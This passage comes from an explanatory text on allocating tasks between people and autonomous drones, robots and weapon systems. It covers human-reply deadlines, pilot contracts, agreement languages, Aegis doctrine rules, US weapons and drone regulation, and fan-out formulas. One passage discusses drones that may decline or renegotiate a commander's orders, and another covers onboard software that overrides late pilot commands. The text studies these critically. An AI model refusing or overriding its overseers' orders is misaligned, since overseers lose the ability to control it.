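| 8 seconds | 6.58 |
| 20 seconds | 5.59 |
| 60 seconds | 1.60 |

A designer doesn't need to set the deadline exactly. Waiting 8 seconds is nearly as good as waiting 5.5, but waiting a minute loses most of the benefit. A deadline can also help when the guard is certainly at the desk, if each extra second of delay does more harm than the last. A ten-second delay may matter little while an intruder is walking up to the fence, but a great deal once the wire is half cut.

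The fallback has to be good enough to use. Scerri and colleagues estimated that a fixed five-minute limit worked well when Friday's decision was about as good as its user's, and very badly when the user's was ten times better. In the second case, it makes more sense to delay the decision. The depot's software might drive a ground vehicle up to the fence line and stop it there, which has little downside and doesn't commit the guard to anything. Delaying helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time is wasted if the guard is about to answer anyway or has gone home.

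The right deadline also depends on where the person is and what they are deciding. Users answered a Friday within about five minutes at their desks but took about an hour on a handheld computer, so a Friday had to change its strategy when its user left the office. Users needed around two days to decide whether to give a talk.

The revised software made many thousands of these decisions, and Scerri and colleagues judged them consistently sensible. However, they were evaluating their own system, in an office where a bad decision usually just annoyed a colleague. Users still wanted some control, so the group let them forbid particular actions or require the software to ask them first.

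### Agreements made before the mission

A rule like this is a working agreement, and setting one before the shift is often better than negotiating during it. One agreement might be that if the guard doesn't answer a question within 20 seconds, the aircraft keeps filming and calls head office. Another might be that no ground vehicle crosses the fence line without the guard's approval. The guard has time to think these agreements through beforehand, and they still apply if the link fails.

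The Cognitive Cockpit project used such agreements to address pilots' dislike of being overridden. Under its scheme, pilot authorisation and control of tasks (PACT), the pilot made a kind of contract with the computer for each task, at one of six levels.

| PACT level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 0, under command | Nothing; the pilot does the task |
| 1, at call | Advises if the pilot asks |
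| 2, advisory | Offers advice |
| 3, in support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it |
| 4, direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action |
| 5, automatic | Acts by itself, though the pilot can interrupt |

Levels 3 and 4 correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale: at the lower level the computer acts only if the pilot consents, and at the higher level it acts unless the pilot vetoes. The pilot could set the contracts while planning the flight and change them in the air. The pilot could also agree in advance that a contract would change automatically in certain conditions. For example, the release of decoys might normally be at level 3 but move to level 4 when a missile warning sounds. The computer then changes the division of tasks, as in adaptive automation, but under a rule the pilot has accepted. This keeps the pilot in authority and lets the computer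 act sooner than it could if the pilot had to delegate the task at that moment.

A rule can still take effect at the wrong moment if the missile warning is false or the pilot has forgotten the agreement. But six levels are easier to remember than ten, and a pilot who set them that morning has a fair chance of predicting what the computer will do.

British researchers later applied similar ideas to drones. *QinetiQ successfully demonstrates UAV autonomy* (2007) describes trials in which a Tornado pilot flew the jet while directing other aircraft through a system designed for up to four drones. A BAC 1-11, a converted airliner, stood in for a drone. According to an earlier FlightGlobal account of the plans, each level of decision would have its own level of autonomy, and software agents would interpret the pilot's decisions for each aircraft. This should spare the pilot from setting every drone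 separately.

Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, made the agreements more explicit by designing a language in which people and software agents can propose, accept, reject and cancel them. An agreement specifies who owes what to whom, and under what condition. It can be an obligation (a ground vehicle must notify the human when it detects a possible enemy) or a prohibition (a drone may not fly over a village). The agent may reject a proposal, but once it accepts, the agreement binds it whenever the condition holds. A general policy binds a whole group, much as a law does, and usually comes from outside the team.

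The same language covers ordinary orders, which the drone doesn't always have to follow as given. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a commander who orders a drone back to the command post. The drone may not have enough battery to get there. If the route lies under enemy fire, it could propose a better one. If it still has an earlier order to photograph something, it may need to ask which order comes first. In each case the commander learns something useful that they wouldn't learn if the drone just set off and failed.

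A military machine that can decline orders poses an obvious danger. A commander who needs the drone back despite enemy fire must be able to insist. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to work out how binding an order should be. A sensible agreement might let the drone object once, then require it to comply.

A deeper problem is making the machine keep to an agreement. If a drone's program has a specific command for turning left, a programmer can switch that command off when someone prohibits left turns. If the program steers by scoring every spot on a map, the programmer has to lower the scores on the left instead. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave open how to do this for a neural network, where no single part corresponds to "left". An agreement that the software can accept but not reliably obey may be worse than none, because the guard will count on it.

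The Dutch group built a prototype in which simulated drones watch over a military compound. The screens stay almost empty until a joint decision is needed, when the commander can call up the drones' cameras and discuss what they have found. The group showed that the prototype's components work together but reported no test with users, so it is unclear whether commanders would make good agreements or remember them under pressure.

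### An aircraft with a late pilot

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) gives a rule for transferring control of an aircraft that may be seconds from a collision. A remote pilot flies the drone over a link with a delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds, and its onboard software can detect and avoid other aircraft. When an intruder appears and no command has arrived from the pilot, a separate program decides whether to wait for one.

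To do this, it looks up how long the drone can safely wait, given the intruder's position, height, speed and heading. Tabassum and Bai calculated these times in advance. Most are between 5 and 10 seconds, and they are shorter when the aircraft are flying towards each other. The program holds the drone's course for the pilot only if both of these conditions are true:

- The safe waiting time is at least 4 seconds.
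- The program doesn't predict that the aircraft will come too close within its look-ahead period.

If either condition fails, the onboard software takes over.

A command that arrives late may no longer be safe. If it is still safe, the drone follows it. Otherwise, the program looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose, such as a sharper climb. If there is none, it looks for one in the same plane, so a climb might become a descent but not a turn. If nothing in that plane is safe, it uses any safe manoeuvre. This is a little like negotiation, because the program substitutes the closest safe manoeuvre it can find for the one the pilot commanded, but the pilot has no chance to respond.

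Tabassum and Bai tested this in 10,000 simulated four-minute encounters, with a computer model in place of a human pilot. The figures below are for a varying delay, which is the more realistic case.

| Measure | Onboard software takes over at once | Program may wait for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Times control passed to the onboard software | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
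| Pilot commands overridden | 7,564 | 0 |
| Unsafe pilot commands adjusted | 0 | 68,019 |
| Computed risk of coming too close, per flight hour | 2.36 in 10 million | 2.81 in 10 million |

The pilot had more influence. In the tests that allowed waiting, about 84% of the adjusted commands kept the direction the pilot had chosen, and the rest kept the plane. No encounter ended in a near mid-air collision.

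The safety results are less clear. With waiting, the aircraft came too close in fewer encounters, but the computed risk rose by about 19%. Tabassum and Bai calculated the risk from the share of recorded points at which the aircraft were too close, so waiting probably led to fewer but longer incidents. They point out that the risk stays in the US aviation regulator's "remote" category. That is weak reassurance, because they divided this share by the total hours simulated, so running the simulation for twice as long would have halved the result. Comparing the two columns is still useful because both cover the same number of hours.

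It seems that an aircraft can often wait a few seconds for its pilot with only a small loss of safety. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the pilot adds, which may be a lot if the pilot knows, for example, that the intruder is a rescue helicopter about to land. The test couldn't measure this benefit because the simulated pilot used standard avoidance software to choose its manoeuvres. It also couldn't show how a real pilot would react when the drone turned harder than commanded.

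### Negotiation in 2025 and 2026

The fullest recent example of people and machines negotiating over tasks is the household robot MICoBot, which can propose, accept and refuse steps of a job in ordinary speech. In one trial, it asked a person on a sofa to open a package with the scissors on the coffee table. The person said there were no scissors there, and told the robot to fetch them and open the package itself. The robot agreed to fetch them but said it couldn't cut. The person then offered to open the package if the robot brought the scissors, and both did so.

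Yu and colleagues had 18 people do household jobs with MICoBot and with a robot run by a language model alone. Teams with MICoBot finished 78% of the jobs, compared with 28% for teams with the other robot. People did about 40% of the steps when working with MICoBot and 18% with the other robot, yet 78% of them preferred MICoBot.

Both robots could talk, so the experiment doesn't compare negotiating with not talking. MICoBot did better largely because it had learned from simulation which steps it was bad at, while the other robot said it would do steps that it then failed. In further tests with simulated people, performance fell sharply when the robot couldn't start a conversation, but only slightly when the human couldn't. The most valuable part of the negotiation may therefore be the robot's ability to say that it needs help. MICoBot relied on GPT-4o, which newer language models have long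 since overtaken, so the gap between the two robots might well be smaller today.

MICoBot follows a fixed plan and takes turns with the person. When one participant wanted it to hold up a toy car while they straightened the tissue paper underneath, MICoBot misunderstood and started talking about the lid and the ribbons.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, argue that constantly accepting or rejecting proposals is tedious and leaves people no way to take the initiative. Their system lets the person start a task without negotiating. A camera tracks which object the person is handling, and the robot picks a different task that won't get in the way. The person can also state a preference aloud, which a language model converts into cost values for allocating tasks. If the person does a step wrong,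 the robot gives top priority to correcting it.

In a trial with 14 people, this made teamwork engaging without increasing reported workload. It suits a shared workbench, where the camera can see the person's hands. A depot guard sitting at a screen gives the software much less to observe, and might dislike having every apparent mistake corrected immediately.

Systems for drones and other vehicles include parts of a negotiation, mostly in simulation. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge whether an underwater vehicle can do a mission before planning it, and this judgment could provide the reasons for a refusal. The operator can take part in both the planning and the mission. *α³-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for drones run by language models, includes a mission in which the drone's software and a human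 operator plan a thermal-camera search together over several exchanges. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the operator checks and corrects the language model's output, for instance by telling it to avoid an area after a weather alert. The system did worse without this feedback.

Machines negotiate more freely with each other. *DynaHMRC* (2026) instructs each robot to propose a division of labour and write a "campaign speech" to become the leader. This may help robots share out work, but a guard watching for an intruder would not have time to read four speeches.

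Military aircraft in recent flight tests have mostly worked by delegation. An F-22 pilot issued directives to the YFQ-44A Fury, and the drone's software carried them out. A supervisor who calls a play in IMPACT can edit the software's proposal, which comes closer to a negotiation, but the supervisor always makes the final decision. Public accounts rarely describe the messages between pilot and drone in detail, so a drone may already be able to reject an order for lack of fuel without this having been reported.

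Time is likely to limit how much people and drones can discuss. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), an operator and language models took 18 seconds on average to break a task into smaller ones. That delay is acceptable when planning a search. But at the north fence, it was worth waiting only 8 seconds for a good answer, so the software would have done better to decide by itself or follow a rule the guard had agreed to before the shift.

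## Task allocation set by a third party

The guard agreed to that rule, but many others at the depot come from people who have never worked a night there. The manufacturer decided that the aircraft would steady itself in a gust but leave a person to identify intruders. The security manager decided that no ground vehicle would cross the fence line without approval, and the aviation authority decided who may fly over the road outside. When the alarm sounds, the guard can negotiate with the software only over what these decisions left open.

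In third-party allocation, a party other than the human and machine doing the work divides the tasks between them. This may be a designer, a commander, a regulator, or a planning program that runs separately from the vehicles. A designer may decide the allocation ten years before the mission, while a planning program can change its allocation every few seconds.

### Fitts's list

The best-known guide for designers comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The guide compared what people did better with what machines did better at the time.

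| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
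| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

A designer using the list would have software scan the wire with a heat camera and calculate which vehicle can arrive first. The guard would interpret the unclear shape and decide how to respond. This is close to how the depot already divides the work. A designer can work it out in about a minute, which probably helps explain why people still use the list 75 years later.

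Some parts of the list are more outdated than others. A cheap computer now stores far more than any guard can remember, and a heat camera can find a warm body in total darkness. The entries on judgment and improvisation remain more accurate, though software is getting closer to human ability in both. A designer who relies on the list therefore has to keep checking it, and a vehicle may stay in service long after the last check.

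The list also leaves out much of what makes people useful to each other. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill object in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation* that it covers mainly physical skills, perception and knowledge of the job. Researchers studying groups in the same decade were already stressing interpersonal skills. Neither column includes, for example, a guard's ability to know when to ask for help or whom to tell about a faulty sensor.

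Even an accurate comparison of people and machines wouldn't always settle who should do a task. People on Earth may well judge Martian terrain better than a rover's software, but Caldwell and colleagues put the one-way signal delay at 4 to 22 minutes. If drivers waited to see the result of each move, ten corrections could take more than seven hours, so they send waypoints and the rover finds its own way around obstacles. Scientists on Earth still choose which targets to study, presumably because that choice is less urgent.

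### Automating whatever can be automated

Many designers skip the comparison. They automate every task that the technology and budget allow, and people do the rest. As Cook and Smallman point out, this defines the human role as whatever automation leaves over, regardless of what people are good at. At the depot, the guard might end up identifying blurry shapes, freeing stuck vehicles, changing batteries and watching a map. People are good at some of these jobs but bad at watching a map for hours.

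This approach is simple to apply and usually saves wages, and when the software is very good, the leftover tasks may be too small to matter. It causes problems when those tasks include the rare, difficult cases and the person has had no recent practice at them.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, raised a broader objection in 2002. They argued that both methods rest on the false assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest. In their view, automation creates new tasks, and people adapt their habits to it in ways the designer's original task list doesn't cover.

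Suppose the guard used to spend three hours a night flying patrols by hand, and the depot then automates them. The software raises 40 false alerts a night, each of which takes two minutes to dismiss, and the guard spends another 25 minutes updating the map of no-go areas. The automation removes 180 minutes of work and adds 105, saving 75. The new work also needs different skills, since a guard hired for skill with the joystick now mostly judges pictures.

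Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can work together instead of who does what, which is much the same advice as Coactive Design gives. They are right that a list of tasks goes out of date as soon as the machine arrives. But the manufacturer still has to decide whether the aircraft will identify people before it can sell the aircraft. A designer who accepts their objection therefore has a harder job, because the allocation has to suit work that doesn't exist yet.

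Cook and Smallman asked experts to allocate tasks for the US Defense Department's planned supervisor of many vehicles, who would take over work that two or three people do today. They interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems. Thirteen of these, from a commercial drone maker, went through the tasks and specified how people and automation share each one now and how they should share it in future. The researchers asked about expected automation but not about preferred screen designs, because earlier work had shown that experts have poor intuitions about displays. This seems a sensible use of the experts' knowledge. But they were predicting a job that none of them had done, so someone would need to check their allocation against real supervisors once there were any.

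### Aegis doctrine statements

A commander can divide the tasks much closer to the event. The US Navy's Aegis system connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and it lets the ship's captain set if-then rules in advance, called doctrine statements. Each statement describes a kind of radar contact by features such as its speed, height, range and heading, and whether it answers an electronic identification signal. It also specifies what the system should do about a match, such as label it, alert the crew or engage it. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the system fires at contacts that match an active statement unless the crew stops it. In other modes, a person has to act before the ship fires a missile.

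The argument for such rules is mostly about time. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second might come over the radar's horizon about 25 kilometres away, which gives the ship about 83 seconds before impact. If four arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to check each one, the checks take 80 seconds, which leaves almost no time to shoot. A captain who has thought about the problem that morning, with charts and advisers available, can probably make a better decision than an officer with 20 seconds.

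The captain's rule can still produce the wrong response to a contact. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it tells the system to engage any unidentified contact closing on the ship faster than 250 metres a second at a height below 100 metres. A propeller-driven attack drone at 50 metres a second would not match, so the system would ignore it. If the captain lowers the threshold to 40, the rule catches the drone, but it may also catch a helicopter or light aircraft flying low with a broken transponder. No speed threshold separates the drone from these other aircraft, so the captain has to use other features or keep a person involved in the decision for slow contacts.

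Doctrine statements resemble the contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit, where a missile warning could move the release of decoys to a more automatic level. But the pilot chose those contracts personally, while an officer on watch may be working under statements that the captain approved before the officer came on duty. The captain is on the same ship, and so is much easier to reach than most third parties, and the crew can switch statements on or off as the threat changes.

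### Handing a drone from one control station to another

Commanders also decide which people control a vehicle, and may transfer control in mid-flight. An aircraft that takes off under one unit's control may be more useful an hour later to another unit 80 kilometres away. NATO's STANAG 4586 is a standard for transferring control across different makes of drone and different countries' control stations.

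The NATO standard's five levels of interoperability follow the same pattern as NIST's authority scale, except that each NIST level includes the ones below it. In the draft third edition, NATO made the levels independent, so one station can control the camera or other payload (level 3) while another controls the aircraft in flight (level 4). A station may also have permission only to monitor, or only to control.

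Suppose a police drone arrives over the depot. The police commander could have the police crew keep flying it and let the guard, who knows the site, control the camera. But the crew can't tell what the guard is looking at, so they might turn the aircraft away while the guard is following someone along the fence. Splitting control between stations lets each person do what they know best, but it also means they need to talk to each other, and the standard's levels don't provide a way to do that.

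NATO's definition of a handover covers passing the aircraft, the payload or both from one control station to another, and transferring control of the data link. A station sends a message requesting a particular level of control over a particular aircraft and receives a reply. Stations can also use these messages to give up control or to override the station that has it. An override is useful if a crew has stopped responding, but dangerous if two crews both think they should be flying the aircraft.

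The electronic exchange can be quick, but the new crew also has to learn what condition the aircraft is in. A new crew would struggle to discover in the air a fault that only the outgoing crew knew about. The UK Ministry of Defence set out the handover paperwork for Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone. The incoming commander filled in 25 lines about the control station, including how much fuel its generators had. The outgoing commander filled in 27 about the aircraft, including its fuel, flying hours, engine hours, known faults and any restrictions on how the crew could fly it. Airborne crews can also hand over control. Unmanned Systems Technology (2023) reports a British demonstration in which two helicopter crews passed control of a drone between them.

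The NATO standard leaves each country to decide who should get control, and when, in its concept of operations, meaning its commanders' plan for using the aircraft. It also doesn't specify how skilled operators must be, so a station could fully meet the standard even if its crew did not know how to fly the aircraft it had just received. The standard does require someone to decide beforehand how the aircraft will respond to a lost link. The operator does this while planning the mission by picking a set of recovery actions, which determines whether the aircraft gives priority to getting home or to finishing the job.

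Standards catalogues list a later edition of STANAG 4586 (NATO, 2017) as current. It covers only aircraft. According to Janes, a newer agreement, STANAG 4817, extends common control arrangements to unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air, from high-level headquarters down to vehicle control stations. This should make it easier for a commander to move a whole mixed fleet between crews, provided the crews are trained to control every type of vehicle in it.

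### What Directive 3000.09 reserves for people

Regulators usually set limits on how tasks are divided and let others decide the details. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets the limits for American weapons. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed vehicles that a person drives remotely or from inside.

The directive's definitions turn on who selects the target.

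| Category | Who selects the target | What happens after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | The weapon may track the target, time the shot and home in |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | An operator can step in and stop the engagement |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The definition doesn't require any means of stopping it |

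The Ukrainian drone that flies its own last 500 metres is semi-autonomous by this test because the pilot chose the car, even if jamming has cut the link and the pilot can't call it back. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that an operator-supervised weapon counts as a kind of autonomous weapon. A person may still be watching that weapon the whole time. The categories therefore rank weapons by who chose the target, and a weapon in a less autonomous category may be harder to stop.

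The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it requires one, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. In every category, the directive requires people to exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment over the use of force, which leaves a great deal to the designer and the commander. A commander might exercise that judgment by approving each shot, or by deciding where and for how long to switch on a weapon that picks its own targets.

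The exemptions show more clearly which risks the Pentagon was willing to accept. Under the 2012 text, human-supervised weapons could select and engage targets without the special review if they were defending crewed bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. They could not select people as targets. An Aegis ship defending itself in Auto-Special seems to fit that description well. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment. An analyst told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. Protecting a machine is a weaker reason to let a weapon choose its own targets than protecting a crew.

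The 2023 text also dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference. The group notes that the directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of weapon failure.

### The directive in 2026, and the Senate's draft

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but in early December it was unclear whether the Pentagon had met it. If it hadn't, the January 2023 text was still in force. The memorandum asks the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter published by his office, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected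 to any revision that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

A Pentagon directive is easy for the Pentagon to change, and Congress may put some of its requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what the committee approved:

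- Systems must allow operators to supervise them, to intervene and to end an engagement.
- They must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- They must give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets.
- No autonomous system or AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also put the existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses. It does not include a ban, proposed in a separate Senate bill, on using AI to help choose nuclear targets. In other respects it supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

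NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill never specifies what human judgment would look like. The list partly fills this gap, because an engineer can check whether a weapon has a stop control and a log. But these are requirements for equipment, so a weapon could meet all of them and still give its operator two seconds to decide. The draft relies on realistic testing to catch problems like this, but the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing. The committee has approved the draft, but both chambers must still pass the final bill and the president must sign it before any of this becomes law.

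The committee also wants a new military command for robotics, responsible for training and doctrine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced his own command, which should begin work by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Either command would be another third party able to decide how soldiers and machines share tasks.

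Other governments have chosen phrases that are about as open to interpretation. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that British policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Before a programmer can implement either phrase, somebody has to turn it into a list of who does what, and two reasonable people could write very different lists.

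### Who watches a drone beyond the horizon

Civil aviation rules can be more specific about jobs. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the sight of anyone on the ground. The aircraft would largely fly themselves, and people would direct them through simple commands. Each company would have an operations supervisor with final authority over the safety and security of all its flights, and a flight coordinator who would oversee aircraft in the air and intervene when necessary.

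The job titles are confusing, because the flight coordinator does what most researchers would call supervision, and the operations supervisor is closer to a manager. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA has in effect decided that an ordinary flight will have no hands-on operator. This is a large change from treating every drone as an aircraft with its own pilot, and it relies much more on the company's procedures and software.

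The proposal also allocates the task of avoiding collisions. Drones would generally give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drone, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). This makes sense because a drone's software can avoid an aircraft much more reliably if it receives the aircraft's position. But the pilot may be badly placed to avoid the drone. A pilot flying at 50 metres a second who first spots a small drone 400 metres ahead has eight seconds to recognise it and turn, and many pilots would never see it.

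The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline of 7 December. The FAA published the proposal about eleven months late, so it could easily miss this deadline too. The two roles remain proposals until the FAA publishes the final rule. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to open up routine drone work in emergency response, inspection and deliveries if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

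### A separate planner

The last kind of third party is a separate planning program. The auction at the north fence handled one task at a time, with each vehicle's software bidding for it. A planner can consider all the tasks together and assign them without using the guard's preferences or bids from the vehicles.

Suppose the depot needs cameras in three places at once. The table gives invented travel times in seconds.

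| | North fence | South gate | Culvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Aircraft 2 | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Ground vehicle 1 | 140 | 120 | 60 |

If the software auctions the north fence first, aircraft 1 wins it with a bid of 30 seconds. Aircraft 2 then has to take the south gate, at 100 seconds, and the ground vehicle takes the culvert, at 60, for a total of 190. A planner would send aircraft 1 to the south gate and aircraft 2 to the north fence, for a total of 40 + 50 + 60 = 150 seconds. A camera would reach the fence 20 seconds later but the gate 60 seconds sooner.

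A person could check all six ways to assign three tasks to three vehicles, but ten tasks and ten vehicles have more than 3.6 million possible assignments. Standard algorithms find the best assignment in a fraction of a second without trying every combination, which is the main reason to leave the job to a program.

The answer depends on what the program counts as best, though, and a person chose that. This planner treats a second at the fence and a second at the gate as equally important, which is wrong if there is an intruder at the fence. Its plan loses 20 seconds at the fence and saves 60 elsewhere, so it stops being the better plan once a second at the fence matters more than three times as much as a second elsewhere. The guard may know that it does, but the planner uses the weights somebody entered when the depot bought the system, so it may look neutral while only applying a designer's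 priorities.

A planner that can update its plan every few seconds may reassign aircraft too often. If the travel times shift slightly as the aircraft move, the best plan may flip back and forth, and both aircraft will keep turning round. The usual solution is to add a penalty for switching. With a penalty of 15 seconds, the planner would reassign an aircraft only when the new plan saves more than 15 seconds. This also helps the guard, who would otherwise have trouble remembering which aircraft was going where.

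### Is it better to settle the division from outside?

People and machines are easier to predict when a third party allocates their tasks. The fence alarm involves at least seven subtasks. If either the guard or the software could do each one, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide the job, even without counting shared subtasks. A guard can rehearse one or two of these divisions until they are automatic, but not all 128. Fixed roles, like the preassigned ones in the IMPACT team experiment, also let a replacement who has never met the rest of the team start work knowing what the others will expect.

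Allocation by a third party also lets people outside the team control what happens inside it. A court, a parliament or an insurer can read a rule and object to it before anyone gets hurt, but nobody can inspect in advance a division of tasks that a guard and an aircraft will work out as they go. This is probably the best argument for outside allocation when weapons are involved. A soldier and a drone that divide tasks themselves may leave the choice of targets to the drone because the soldier is busy, and the public has an interest in whether that option is open to them.

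However, the third party has to decide before the facts are known. Suppose a rule suits 95% of the depot's alarms. At six alarms a night, it will be wrong about 110 times a year. Most of those cases will be harmless, but whoever wrote the rule can't tell in advance which ones won't be. The captain's speed threshold and the planner's weights have the same weakness. Adding exceptions helps only until the guard can no longer remember them all.

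The people who notice the mistake may also lack the authority to correct it. The guard might see a child in the culvert and have a ground vehicle that could reach her in a minute, but it needs the security manager's approval to cross the fence, and the manager is asleep. Waiting for approval loses time, but a guard who sends the vehicle without it may be fired and may still have to explain what happened.

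A good outside rule should therefore specify who can override it on the spot, for how long, and what they must record. Allowing overrides reduces predictability somewhat, but much less than having no rule. Letting a guard override every limit would be reckless, and a ban on attacking people should probably have no local exception. For a camera vehicle crossing a fence, a logged override that expires after ten minutes seems enough.

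How much local authority people need depends partly on how quickly they can reach whoever made the rule. Astronauts on a spacewalk now wait for controllers on Earth to write or change their procedures, which works when the answer comes back within seconds. Caldwell and colleagues cite evidence that this won't work on Mars, where a reply could take up to 44 minutes and the link may go down completely. They also expect software to take on much of the monitoring, because a crew of three to six can't do all of Mission Control's work. The astronauts would be able to take the software's functions back.

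## How many vehicles one person can control

Regulators can also limit how many vehicles one person controls. Under US civil rules, a person may fly only one small drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Companies that stage light shows obtain waivers and have one pilot launch hundreds of drones, but each drone follows a preprogrammed path. The depot guard's job is much harder, even with only four vehicles, because nobody knows where the next alarm will be.

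Supporters of supervision expect one person to direct many vehicles in unpredictable work too. Richard Drake makes the military case in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Most cheap military drones still need at least one person each, and training a pilot takes three or four weeks. Drake doubts that NATO countries could train enough people to fly thousands of drones individually. If software handled the navigation and kept the drones apart, a small team could send one to find a target, another to confirm it and a third to strike.

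Sceptics reply that a person will run out of attention long before running out of drones to control. Drake agrees that attention is the limiting factor, so the dispute is about how much attention each vehicle needs, which researchers can measure.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can control effectively at once. The usual estimate uses two measurements, neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, defines NT as how long a vehicle can be expected to perform acceptably with no attention, and IT as how long, on average, a person must spend with the vehicle to maintain or restore acceptable performance.

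Suppose each of the depot's vehicles can go 60 seconds without the guard, who then needs 20 seconds to deal with it. Once the guard has finished with one vehicle, there are 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is long enough to help three others. The guard can therefore control four:

*fan-out* = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 20 + 1 = 4

The 1 in the formula stands for the vehicle the guard has just finished with. A vehicle under direct control has a neglect time of about zero, so the formula correctly gives a fan-out of one. Either doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds would raise the guard's fan-out to seven. A manufacturer can therefore increase fan-out by improving either the autopilot, to lengthen neglect time, or the screen, to shorten interaction time.

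The same aircraft can have very different fan-outs, depending on what performance counts as acceptable. If the aircraft only have to stay in the air, their neglect time might be ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 31. If each has to keep its camera on a running person, neglect time might be five seconds, and the guard can manage only one aircraft.

### Waiting time

A vehicle that needs help rarely gets it at once. The guard has to notice the problem, choose which vehicle to help and remember what it was doing. Researchers later added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

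*fan-out* = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the guard takes 10 seconds to get started on each vehicle, the fan-out falls from four to 60 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 3. A better screen that halves the interaction time would then raise the fan-out only from three to four, compared with from four to seven without the delay.

The formula is less accurate when a vehicle waits because the guard is busy with another one. It then counts the same time twice, as interaction time for one vehicle and waiting time for the other.

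Even an accurate fan-out is an upper limit and a poor target for how many vehicles to assign. With four vehicles and no waiting, the guard is busy for the whole of every 80-second cycle and has no time to phone the police. With three vehicles, the guard would have 20 seconds free in each cycle.

The formula also works only if the vehicles need help at different times, and fog or jamming might affect all of them at once. If all four need the guard at the same moment, and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits a minute. If a vehicle crashes after 45 seconds without help, the guard will lose the last one, even though four vehicles seem manageable judging by the averages.

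Vehicles that have to coordinate cause a different problem, because the guard may need to check each one's movements against the others'. Suppose this adds five seconds to each interaction for every other vehicle in the group. In a group of four, each interaction then takes 35 seconds instead of 20, and the formula gives a fan-out of 2.7. In a group of three, each interaction takes 30 seconds and the fan-out is three, so coordination reduces the number of vehicles the guard can control from four to three.

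Coordination by software, however, can have the opposite effect. The guard may give one instruction to a whole group, so the formula applies to groups instead of vehicles. A person with a fan-out of four would then control four groups, or 100 vehicles if each group has 25. This probably explains much of the gap between the sceptics' three or four and the advocates' hundred or more.

### Eight minutes in a doomed building

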